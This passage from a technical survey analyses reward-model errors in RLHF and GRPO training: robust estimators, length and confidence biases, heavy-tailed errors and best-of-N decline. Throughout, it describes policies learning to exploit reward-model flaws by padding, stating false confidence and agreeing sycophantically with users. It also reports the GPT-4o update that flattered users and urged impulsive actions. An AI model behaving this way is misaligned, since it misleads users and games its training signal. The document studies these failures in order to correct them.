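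In ordinary GRPO, this correction has no effect if J is positive and the same for every response in a group. Subtracting the group mean cancels the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor 1/J. The correction can help in variants that only subtract the mean, where it restores the size of the signal relative to a KL penalty. It can also make a verifier with a negative J usable, because dividing by a negative number reverses the verdicts, but the developer has to know that the verifier does worse than chance.

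### Trimmed means in Q-learning

Robust Q-learning requires an upper limit on how many errors there are, but no model of how they arise. In 2024, Maity and Mitra used a trimmed mean that splits the past rewards for each state-action pair into two halves, one to set the cutoffs and the other to compute the average. This estimate is reliable only with high probability, so the method also limits it to a range that narrows as data accumulate.

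The original method received a reward for every state and action in each round. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2026), Maity and Mitra extended it to a learner that observes only the reward of the action it takes. Their error bound has one part that shrinks with more data and one that remains:

σ√ε / (λ(1 − γ)).

Here σ is an upper bound on the standard deviation of the clean rewards, γ is the discount factor that gives later rewards less weight, and λ is how often the learner visits its rarest state-action pair. No method can do better than order σ√ε/(1 − γ). For ε = 1% and γ = 0.9, this limit is about one standard deviation, ignoring constants. If the rarest pair makes up a thousandth of all visits, the method's bound is a thousand times as large.

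A third version, from *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026), closes this gap by collecting a large batch of observations before each update, so that a single observation has less influence. The remaining error due to corrupted rewards then no longer depends on λ. Maity and Mitra also show that if the range of the clean values is known, clipping every observation to that range reduces the unavoidable error of an estimated mean from order √ε to order ε.

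These methods rely on each visit to an action having a new chance of returning a reward without error. In the special case where the clean reward for an action is always the same number, more than half of the observations will eventually equal that number, and their median recovers it exactly. For example, observations of 1, 1, −50, 1 and 1 have a median of 1.

### Medians and M-estimators inside the group

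GRPO keeps no history of rewards for each response, so one unusual score can distort the comparison within a group. In a group with scores of 2, 3, 4 and 15, the mean is 6, and training discourages the response that scored 4 even if the policy usually does worse. *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) calls this a sign flip. In one experiment, deliberately reversing 5% of the advantages lowered final accuracy by about 4 points.

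Kim's method samples one extra response, subtracts the median instead of the mean, and divides by the median distance from the median. It then leaves out the response at the median, whose advantage is zero. A small Qwen model trained this way with four responses per update scored 84.0% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, compared with 81.3% with ordinary GRPO. Sampling an extra response but keeping the mean gave 80.4%, so the extra response does not explain the gain. With eight responses per update, the two methods scored 84.6% and 84.5%.

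The method mainly addresses chance variation in small groups, not wrong scores. It also behaves oddly when rewards are only right or wrong. More than half of the scores in any group of odd size then equal the median, so the median distance from it is zero. Every score in the majority gets an advantage of zero, and the small constant that prevents division by zero sets the scale for the rest. Kim notes that it is unclear whether the method would help with learned reward models.

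Learned reward models can produce extreme scores. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows why a robust average alone does not help against them. As one score grows, so does the standard deviation. The advantage of the extreme response approaches √(G − 1), where G is the group size, while all the other advantages become nearly equal. The policy then learns almost nothing about which of the other responses are better.

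Their remedy has two steps. First, the method estimates the centre of the group with M-estimators. It computes one for each of several blocks of scores, using a smooth relative of Huber's loss, and combines the results. Second, it passes each score's distance u from this centre through a function that levels off at κ:

bounded distance = u / √(1 + (u/κ)²)

Dividing these bounded distances by their own typical size gives the advantages. The effect is easy to see in a group with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 600, using the median of 2.5 as a simple centre and κ = 1:

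| Score | Ordinary advantage | Robust centre only | Robust centre and bounded distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.58 | −0.01 | −1.15 |
| 2 | −0.58 | −0.00 | −0.62 |
| 3 | −0.57 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| 600 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1.38 |

Li and colleagues took 5,000 saved groups of 16 scores from a learned reward model and shifted one score at a time, by up to 16 standard deviations of all the scores. They then measured how much of the original contrast between the other 15 advantages remained. At a shift of 16 standard deviations, ordinary GRPO kept 3.6% of the contrast, the robust centre alone kept 3.5%, and the full calculation kept 52%. At 4 standard deviations, GRPO kept 14.5% and the full calculation kept 52.9%.

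Scores within a group typically had a standard deviation of 0.165, compared with 1.165 for all scores together. The largest shift was therefore about 113 times the typical standard deviation within a group. The test shows that the calculation withstands such errors, but it does not measure how often reward models make them.

The training results suggest that extreme scores were not the main problem. With a learned reward model, the robust advantages raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.0 point. The complete method, which also changes how training combines token probabilities, gained 4.0 points. That change alone gained 2.2 points. The complete method gained 2.1 points even with a rule-based verifier, whose rewards have a limited range.

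Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier method from the same group in *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It uses an M-estimator for the centre but keeps the ordinary standard deviation. They trained pairs of models that criticize each other's answers, and added noise with very heavy tails to the rewards. For the smallest model, accuracy rose from 22.5% to 32.5% on a benchmark with 40 problems (four more problems solved), but only from 56.0% to 56.6% on MATH-500. A robust centre can help somewhat, but the later test shows that it does not protect the other responses from one extreme score.

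### Redrawn and repeated errors

A fixed reward model repeats its errors, so if it scores a response 2 points too high, the average and median of a hundred scorings will also be 2 points too high. The Q-learning methods would record −50 at every visit and correctly detect no disagreement among the observations.

The J analysis changes just as much when the verifier's errors are fixed instead of random. Suppose a policy is right half the time and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so that J is 0.6. If every verdict is a new draw, accuracy rises towards 100%. If the verifier instead always accepts the same 30% of wrong answers and always rejects the same 10% of right ones, accepted right answers make up 45% of the policy's responses and accepted wrong ones 15%. Both earn a reward of 1 every time, so the rewards don't favour either. If all accepted responses become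 more common by the same factor, the policy ends up right 75% of the time. A policy that starts out right 10% of the time ends up right 25% of the time.

By the end of training, the policy gives only answers that the verifier accepts. The false-positive rate on its own wrong answers has risen from 30% to 100%, and J has fallen from 0.6 to 0. So if the errors repeat, J measured before training is a poor predictor of where training will end. Rad and colleagues mention that error rates may drift as the policy changes, but they kept them fixed in their experiments.

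Repeated errors can still act like random ones if they follow no pattern. A language model rarely writes the same long response twice, so each new response would in effect bring a new random draw. This is probably why models tolerated Lv and colleagues' flipped questions. All responses to a flipped question shared the error, but the flips were unrelated across questions, and what the policy learned from the other questions outweighed them.

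A trained network's errors probably follow a pattern, because the network gives similar responses similar scores. Verifier errors also cluster. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures on eight responses to the same prompt, where independent errors would give 0, though differences in prompt difficulty may account for part of it. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, random flips of up to 15% of groups did little harm. But when they trained with a real verifier, a 4-billion-parameter language model, the best reward levelled off at 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter verifier. Errors can do far more damage when they depend on a property that the policy can learn to produce.

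Robust advantages do not stop the policy from learning a repeated error. In the group with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 600, the bounded calculation lowers the advantage of the response scored 600 from 1.73 to 1.38, which is still the highest in the group. The bounding function never changes the sign of a distance, so training still makes an overscored response more likely.

As such responses become more common, they also shift the centre of the group. Suppose one type of response always gets too high a score. If the policy writes it 20% of the time, about 0.15% of groups of 16 will contain more than eight such responses. That share rises to 40% of groups if the policy writes it 50% of the time, and to 72% at 60%. In those groups, the median lies among the overscored responses, and the good responses below it get negative advantages. Training has then pushed the share of bad scores past the median's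 breakdown point.

Repeating a judgment works well when the errors are new each time. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, and a developer takes the majority of three independent verdicts. The error rates fall to 21.6% and 2.8%, and J rises from 0.60 to 0.76. Asking several different judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

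Medians and M-estimators also make updates steadier with a fixed reward model. They let the policy learn from the other 15 responses when one score is extreme, and they reduce sign flips when a developer samples only two or four responses per prompt. As a result, the policy learns the reward model's preferences more reliably, including the wrong ones.

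## Biases that run through the whole reward model

Some errors affect nearly every response that a reward model scores. If the model gives slightly too much credit for length, it scores long answers too high and short ones too low, but no single score stands out as wrong. The errors are moderate, but they all favor the same trait, and a policy can raise its scores by changing that one trait in its responses. The best-documented examples are preferences for long answers, confident wording, certain formats and agreement with the user.

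### Length, confidence and style

A test for length bias has to vary length while keeping correctness fixed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) does this with school math problems from GSM8K. For each problem, a language model wrote a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words), and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded. The paper tests five reward models, an older one based on DeBERTa (a small language model) and four recent ones, including the leader on RewardBench 2.

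All five models showed a length bias, but its direction varied. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance on answers of ordinary length, yet usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several of the recent models chose the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

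Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five models scored wrong answers higher without this hedge than with it. When only the correct answer carried the hedge, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

A subtler bias is toward the style of particular language models. For 4,800 responses, the team measured how probable each one was under one language model compared with nine others. The correlation between this relative probability and the reward averaged only about 0.1, but it was 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. A correlation of 0.4 would account for about 16% of the variation in reward ranks.

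Length bias also affects ordinary benchmark comparisons. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested FsfairX, a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, on part of the first RewardBench. FsfairX picked the better response 95.1% of the time when that response was longer and 77.9% of the time when it was shorter.

### Agreement with the user

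Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Fein and colleagues tested a simple form of it by taking only questions on which a reward model scored the correct option highest, then adding a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The reward models favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, and the RewardBench 2 leader did so in 31%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used prompts that ask a factual question and signal a false belief. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 responses that endorse the belief and 64 that correct it, then scored all 128 with public reward models. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the endorsements did on roughly 30–40%. Some of these may be questions that the reward model could not answer anyway, which Fein and colleagues had excluded.

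What a policy makes of such a gap follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/τ). For a given prompt,

new odds of agreeing = old odds × M(agreeing) / M(correcting),

where M is the average of exp(r/τ) over the reference policy's responses of that kind. Suppose every agreeing response scores 0.2 points higher than every correcting one. At a τ of 0.05, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, so a policy that agreed 20% of the time would agree 93% of the time. Because the exponential favors extreme scores, a few very high-scoring agreeing responses can have the same effect even if agreement scores lower on average.

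Shapira and colleagues checked the prediction with best-of-N. They split the prompts by whether agreeing or correcting responses scored higher on average, using responses from a different model than the one they then sampled from. As N increased, best-of-N returned agreeing responses more often on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often on prompts where correction scored higher.

GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, went wrong in this way after an update that OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and started restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term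 feedback and reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A modest change in weights can be enough to turn a penalty for flattery into a reward. Suppose the primary signal lowers a flattering response's score by 0.3 points and user ratings raise it by 0.5. With weights of 80% and 20%, the combined score falls by 0.14 points, but with weights of 60% and 40% it rises by 0.02, and training starts to encourage flattery.

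Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the automated evaluations looked good and the users in a trial liked it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Its trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used, so they were unlikely to expose that signal's bias. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and has not published an experiment that isolates the cause.

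### Why there is no clean majority

Epsilon-contamination requires that most of the data be right. Under a length bias, every score contains some credit for length. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points per 100 words to the true reward of five responses:

| Length in words | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 300 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 400 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
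| 500 | 2.2 | 4.7 |

The ranking is exactly backwards, yet no score is an outlier. The mean, the median, the trimmed mean and the Huber estimate of the proxy rewards are all 4.1, so training favors the 500-word response whichever of them GRPO subtracts. Neither sampling more responses nor averaging several reward models that share the bias would help.

More labels don't remove a bias towards agreement if the annotators share it. Shapira and colleagues analyze a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons, with no sampling error. It still scores agreement higher than correction if the annotators' log-odds of choosing the agreeing response over the correcting one are positive on average. Annotators may find the agreeing response kinder, or they may share the user's misconception. The team conjectures that shared misconceptions have a stronger effect when the person who wrote the prompt also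 labels the responses.

A small share of bad labels can also bias nearly all of a reward model's scores. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, added two kinds of misleading pairs to a training set of about 71,600 comparisons. In 0.7% of the training pairs, the preferred response differed from the other only in being in bold type. In another 1.4%, it differed only in being formatted as a list. The resulting reward model preferred bold responses 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Few ordinary comparisons isolate formatting, so these pairs probably determined almost entirely how the model scored it, like the rare inputs in Chen and colleagues' regression example. The share of bad labels, ε, was only about 2%, so it is a poor guide to how widely the bias affects scores.

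Bounded perturbation describes the size of the errors better. In the table, shifting all scores by a suitable constant brings each one within 1 point of the truth. The response with the highest score can then be at most 2 points worse than the best one, and here it is 0.8 points worse. But the bound allows any error of up to 1 point in either direction, so optimizing for the worst case still selects the 500-word response. A developer who knows the direction of the error can subtract 0.5 points per 100 words and recover the true ranking. The bound also depends on the range of lengths. If responses can have up to 5,000 words, δ grows from 1 to more than 12.

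### A small preference and a policy that can write more

The damage depends on how far the policy can move in the favored direction. Let L be the length of a response in hundreds of words. Suppose padding costs readers 0.05 points per 100 words, and the reward model overcredits length by 0.15:

- true reward = quality − 0.05 × L
- proxy reward = true reward + 0.15 × L = quality + 0.10 × L

If responses from the reference policy average 400 words with a standard deviation of 100, and their quality varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation between length and proxy reward is only about 0.1. Length then explains 1% of the variation in scores.

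Suppose that training can improve quality by at most 2 points. After that, only longer answers can raise the proxy reward. Going from 400 to 4,000 words adds 3.6 points to the proxy reward, more than quality can add, and takes 1.8 points off the true reward. If the policy improves quality first, true reward rises by 2 points and then falls by 1.8, while proxy reward keeps rising. A small linear bias can thus produce overoptimization even when no individual error is extreme.

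A KL penalty limits this kind of damage fairly well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the solution for linear rewards and normally distributed features. For length alone, it is

shift in average length = slope × variance of length / τ.

With a slope of 0.10, a variance of 1 and a τ of 0.05, the average answer grows by 200 words, which takes 2 nats of KL divergence and lowers true reward by 0.1 points. Halving τ doubles the increase in length but quadruples the divergence. A divergence of 4.6 nats, enough for a policy to switch entirely to a corrupt 1% of responses, would lengthen the average answer here by only about 300 words.

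### Subtracting a known bias

If the direction of a bias is known, the obvious remedy is to subtract it. A length penalty does this directly. Fein and colleagues do it inside the reward model, using its internal representation h of a response. They average h over padded answers and over concise ones, and scale the difference between the two averages to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for padding. They then remove the part of h that lies along p:

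corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The score is a linear function of h with weights w, so the correction subtracts (p · h)(w · p) from it. This works like a length penalty but uses the reward model's own representation of length. It requires no retraining.

On RewardBench 2, the correction reduced the DeBERTa model's correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Averaged over the five reward models, accuracy on that benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, while best-of-64 accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The correction also reduced the penalty for hedging and, in three models, a preference for answers at certain positions in a list.

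Fein and colleagues could not use a simple linear fix to reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or accepting other losses. That makes sense, because agreement deserves credit only when the user is right, and a single direction for agreement does not encode whether the user is right. They also consider model style too entangled with content for this kind of fix.

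Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty that applies only when a response agrees with a false belief:

penalty = τ × log(M(agreeing) / M(correcting)), or zero if this is negative.

In the earlier example, the penalty is 0.2 points, equal to the unearned lead. They prove that the penalty produces the policy closest to the ordinary optimized policy among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference policy. The proof assumes a reliable detector for such agreement, and they did not train a model with the penalty. They warn that a policy could exploit the detector's systematic errors.

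Shinoda and colleagues look for neurons whose activity tracks one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and overlap with the prompt. They fix these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median activity, so that their activity no longer differs between responses. For FsfairX, this barely changed accuracy on comparisons where the better response was shorter (77.9% to 78.0%), whereas a length penalty raised it to 85.1%. The penalty lowered accuracy where the better response was longer, but the neuron method did not.

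When a smaller reward model labeled data for training Llama-3-8B, the neuron method raised the trained model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 47.5% to 50.1%, while the length penalty lowered it to 40.2%. After a statistical adjustment for length, the win rate was higher with the penalty (44.5%) than with the neuron method (41.9%).

### Training without the bias

Li and colleagues apply their information-theoretic method during training. They train a small classifier to predict whether the preferred response in a pair is longer, using the difference between the two responses' representations. The reward model's loss penalizes how much better the classifier predicts a pair's own length label than labels from other pairs. This pushes the representations to contain less information about relative length, including nonlinear relationships.

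The method only slightly reduced the correlation between length and reward on a benchmark, from 0.533 to 0.468. It removed nearly all of the artificial preference for bold text and lists, bringing both to about 51–52%. It also helped in a test of sycophancy. Li and colleagues inserted the sentence "Yes, you are right." into training responses, more often into preferred ones. With the heaviest contamination, accuracy when the same sentence preceded the worse response was 79.7% with ordinary training and 86.2% with the method.

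Another option is to change the data. Lamparth and colleagues describe a method that pairs each prompt with responses written for other prompts and marks those as losers. If the question is about taxes, a short answer about taxes then beats a long, well-formatted one about volcanoes, so length and formatting predict the winner less well. But these pairs mainly train the model to detect relevance, and may do little to correct the scores of two relevant answers.

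*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) makes the biases visible by building the reward from separate criteria. The paper derives 329 criteria from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and uses 89 of them in experiments. A language model scores each response on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores, with weights fitted to the model's own rankings. For one of three models, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages it. Replacing that weight with a penalty made the trained model's ratings of a text depend much less on whether the user claimed to like the text.

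### How much credit length deserves

Longer answers often contain more, so some of the correlation between length and reward is justified. Li and colleagues note that developers ask annotators to choose informative responses, which tend to be longer. But in their training data, the preferred responses were shorter on average (623 tokens against 707), and the ordinary reward model still favored longer ones. They see this as a spurious rule, but it could also partly reflect useful detail in the longer responses, and we can't distinguish the two from a correlation.

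A correction for length bias should therefore not aim for zero correlation between reward and length. Suppose the proxy reward rises by 0.10 points per 100 words and the true reward rises by 0.05, because longer answers are more complete. Removing the proxy's whole slope would create a bias towards short answers as large as the original bias towards long ones.

Shinoda and colleagues report such a reversal. When they used regression to remove the overall relationship between length and reward from FsfairX, its accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on comparisons where the worse response had the more elaborate style, but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% where the better response did. The math test by Fein and colleagues avoids some of the ambiguity because it pads an answer without changing its correctness. They concede that the right trade-off is harder to measure for open-ended questions, where extra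 detail may be what the question calls for.

### When the pressure moves to another bias

Removing one bias can also strengthen the effect of another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. Without the penalty, stated confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens but raised average stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, and sycophancy did not change measurably.

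They call this reward bias substitution. Hedges take up words, so a penalty on length also discourages hedging. But the experiment used the top-ranked reward model on RewardBench 2, and Fein and colleagues had found that this model already undervalued correct answers that were padded. The penalty may therefore have worsened an existing bias towards short answers, and part of the lost accuracy may come from answers that were simply too short.

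The linear example shows when substitution occurs. Suppose the reward model adds 0.10 points per standard deviation of length and another 0.10 per standard deviation of confident tone, and τ is 0.05. The shift in confidence also depends on how the two features vary together in the reference policy:

| Correlation of length and confidence | Shift in confidence with both biases | Shift after removing the length bias |
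|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 standard deviation | 2 standard deviations |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 |

If longer answers are usually more hedged, the two biases partly cancel, and removing one doubles the effect of the other. If longer answers are usually more confident, removing the length bias reduces both problems. The reward model, and therefore its score on a fixed benchmark, is the same in every row. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that even a benchmark that includes the true rewards of its responses cannot distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, because the result depends on the policy that developers later train.

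Sycophancy can also be linked to length. The team studied 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In all the chosen posts, other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favor sycophantic responses.

Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. They recommend testing a corrected reward model with best-of-N or a short training run on at least two different reference policies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. This test would still miss any bias that nobody chose to measure. Gaebler and colleagues raise the same concern about their own method, since a new penalty could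 shift optimization pressure to a behavior missing from the list of criteria.

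## Errors among the highest-scoring responses

A length bias shifts nearly every score a little, but strong selection depends much more on the few highest-scoring responses than on the rest. With 64 samples, best-of-N returns a response from the top 1.1% of the reference policy's scores half the time. With 1,000 samples, it returns one from the top 0.07% half the time. A reward model that scores 99% of responses accurately can therefore still select badly if its errors are among the highest-scoring responses.

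Among the highest-scoring responses, the outcome depends on how quickly the chance of an error above t falls as t grows. Errors are heavy-tailed if this chance falls more slowly than exponentially, as in a power law, where it might fall as 1/t³. They are light-tailed if it falls at least exponentially fast, as in a normal distribution.

### High proxy reward at almost no KL divergence

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the sum of the true reward and an error. It proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy cannot have a noticeably higher true reward. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, after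 Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a threshold t and a constant c, and raise the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t. These responses score at least t, so they add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is approximately

(c/t) × log[(c/t) / P(score above t)].

For a heavy-tailed score, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the product shrinks to zero as t rises. For an exponential tail, the logarithm grows as fast as t, and the cost stays near c. With c = 1, a power law with P(score above t) = 1/t³ compares with an exponential tail as follows:

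| Threshold t | Power law: gain in proxy reward | Power law: KL divergence (nats) | Exponential: gain in proxy reward | Exponential: KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.002 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 0.00003 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The gain can be arbitrarily large. With c = 100 and a threshold of a million, the power law gives a gain of 150 points at 0.003 nats. The construction also works for language models because a response is a sequence of tokens, so suitable next-token probabilities can produce any distribution over complete responses.

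Light-tailed errors lead to the opposite result if they are also independent of the true reward. If the true reward is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, the best policy under a KL penalty can reach any true reward once the penalty is weak enough. Under slightly stronger assumptions, Kwa and colleagues find the same contrast for a policy that picks at random among responses scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true reward returns to its starting value if errors are heavy-tailed, but grows without limit if their tails are sufficiently light.

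The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. In the power-law example, the reference policy produces a response scoring above a million once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so no training run would sample one. Kwa and colleagues also think it more likely that, under an ordinary penalty, proxy reward and KL divergence would both grow, so true reward could grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed value. A policy trained this way can raise its proxy reward by making a rare error more extreme, and keep its KL divergence unchanged by giving up some quality in its other responses.

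A different penalty can close this loophole. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose Rényi divergence, which for an order α above 1 is

1/(α − 1) × log of the average of (new probability / old probability)^α,

with the average taken over the reference policy's responses. Raising the ratio to a power makes large increases in probability expensive. In the power-law example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 4.6 at a threshold of 100 to 9.2 at 10,000, while the KL divergence falls towards zero. As α increases, the Rényi divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is the quantity that a quantilizer limits.

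Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the average proxy reward finite when the chance of a score above t falls roughly as exp(−t^θ). This holds even when θ is below 1, which makes the tail heavy. In their experiments, which include artificially heavy-tailed rewards, higher Rényi orders kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did. The theorem limits inflation of the proxy reward but doesn't ensure that the true reward rises.

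### Tail measurements on two reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normal. An outlier made Starling's scores for random tokens ambiguous, but random tokens poorly represent what a language model writes.

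Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so token sequences with high Starling scores were also searched for directly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, but Llama would write it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of proxy reward and diverge from Llama by 13 nats, which is far less reward per nat than ordinary selection gives.

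These results make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for these two models on ordinary text, but they can't exclude rare errors. If one response in 100,000 belonged to a badly overscored type, a sample of 16,000 would contain none of them 85% of the time. The results also measure the whole score rather than the error alone. A light-tailed score usually means a light-tailed error, though Kwa and colleagues note possible exceptions.

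If errors were light-tailed and independent of the true reward, optimization should not have lowered the gold score in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, but it did. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, because a policy optimized for high error may produce features that people dislike. They also mention that Gao's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

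Errors that depend on the true reward can do harm even when they are unbiased. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The average error is zero at every level of true reward, and both the rewards and the errors have light tails. But a score of 10 almost always belongs to a mediocre response with a large error, because a true reward of 10 is much less likely. By Bayes' rule, as the score cutoff rises, the average true reward of the selected responses approaches 1, the top of the mediocre range, instead of growing without limit. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0.

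### What a very high score says about quality

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give an exact formula for what best-of-N achieves. Rank the reference policy's responses to a prompt by score and let Q(u) be the average true reward at quantile u, so that Q(0.99) refers to responses that outscore 99% of the others. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

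The weight N u^(N−1) is the probability density of the highest quantile among N samples, and it moves towards u = 1 as N grows. One more sample changes the result only if it beats the current best, so V(N) can fall only if Q falls somewhere. V(N) also can't have more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(N) does the same, and a developer can safely stop at the first N where another sample no longer helps.

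Whether Q falls at the top depends on the errors. Suppose half of all responses are right, with a true reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a true reward of 0. A right response that scores s has an error of s − 1, and a wrong one has an error of s. The odds that the response is right are therefore the probability density of an error of s − 1 divided by that of an error of s. Three error distributions, each with a scale of 1, give very different answers:

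| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% right | 73% right | 75% right |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 73% | 51% |

Under a normal distribution, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that a response that scores 10 is almost certainly right. The Laplace distribution has exponential tails, so each extra point of error makes the error rarer by the same factor. The Student-t distribution has power-law tails, where errors of 99 and 100 are almost equally likely, so a score of 100 provides almost no information about quality.

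Gui and colleagues prove this pattern for any true reward with a limited range, provided the errors are independent of it. With normal errors, best-of-N keeps improving towards the highest possible reward, though very slowly. With Laplace errors it reaches a plateau, and with heavy-tailed errors it eventually returns to the reference policy's average. In the example with right and wrong answers, the best N for Student-t errors is 11 with 3 degrees of freedom and 22 to 24 with 5. These values barely change when all errors triple.

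In simulations with N up to 512, a more accurate reward model delayed the decline but did not prevent it. For a heavy-tailed error with 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation between proxy and true reward from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30 points, on a scale where true rewards ran from −1.7 to 1.7. With 30 degrees of freedom, no decline appeared by N = 512, although the theory predicts one eventually.

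### When bad responses have more variable scores

Normally distributed errors can also cause a decline if their spread depends on the true reward. Suppose right responses have normally distributed scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while wrong ones have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. If half of all responses are right, 67% of those scoring 2 are right. That share falls to 45% at a score of 3, 14% at 4, and 1.5% at 5.

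Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are normal and their spread is widest at one level of true reward, best-of-N converges to that level as N grows. If the spread is widest for the worst responses, best-of-N with a large N picks the worst responses. This happens because the logarithm of a normal density at score s contains the term −s²/(2σ²), where σ is the spread, while the term containing the true reward grows only in proportion to s. At large scores, the difference in spread therefore outweighs any difference in true reward.

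A benchmark can easily miss this. One simulated reward model of this kind ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but the true reward of the responses it selected peaked at N = 32 and fell 0.6 points by N = 512, on a scale from −1.7 to 1.7. Light-tailed errors can therefore produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed, as long as scores vary more for bad responses than for good ones.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where the decline begins. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). If right answers have the higher mean and wrong ones the larger spread, the two maxima are equal at

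n* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)].

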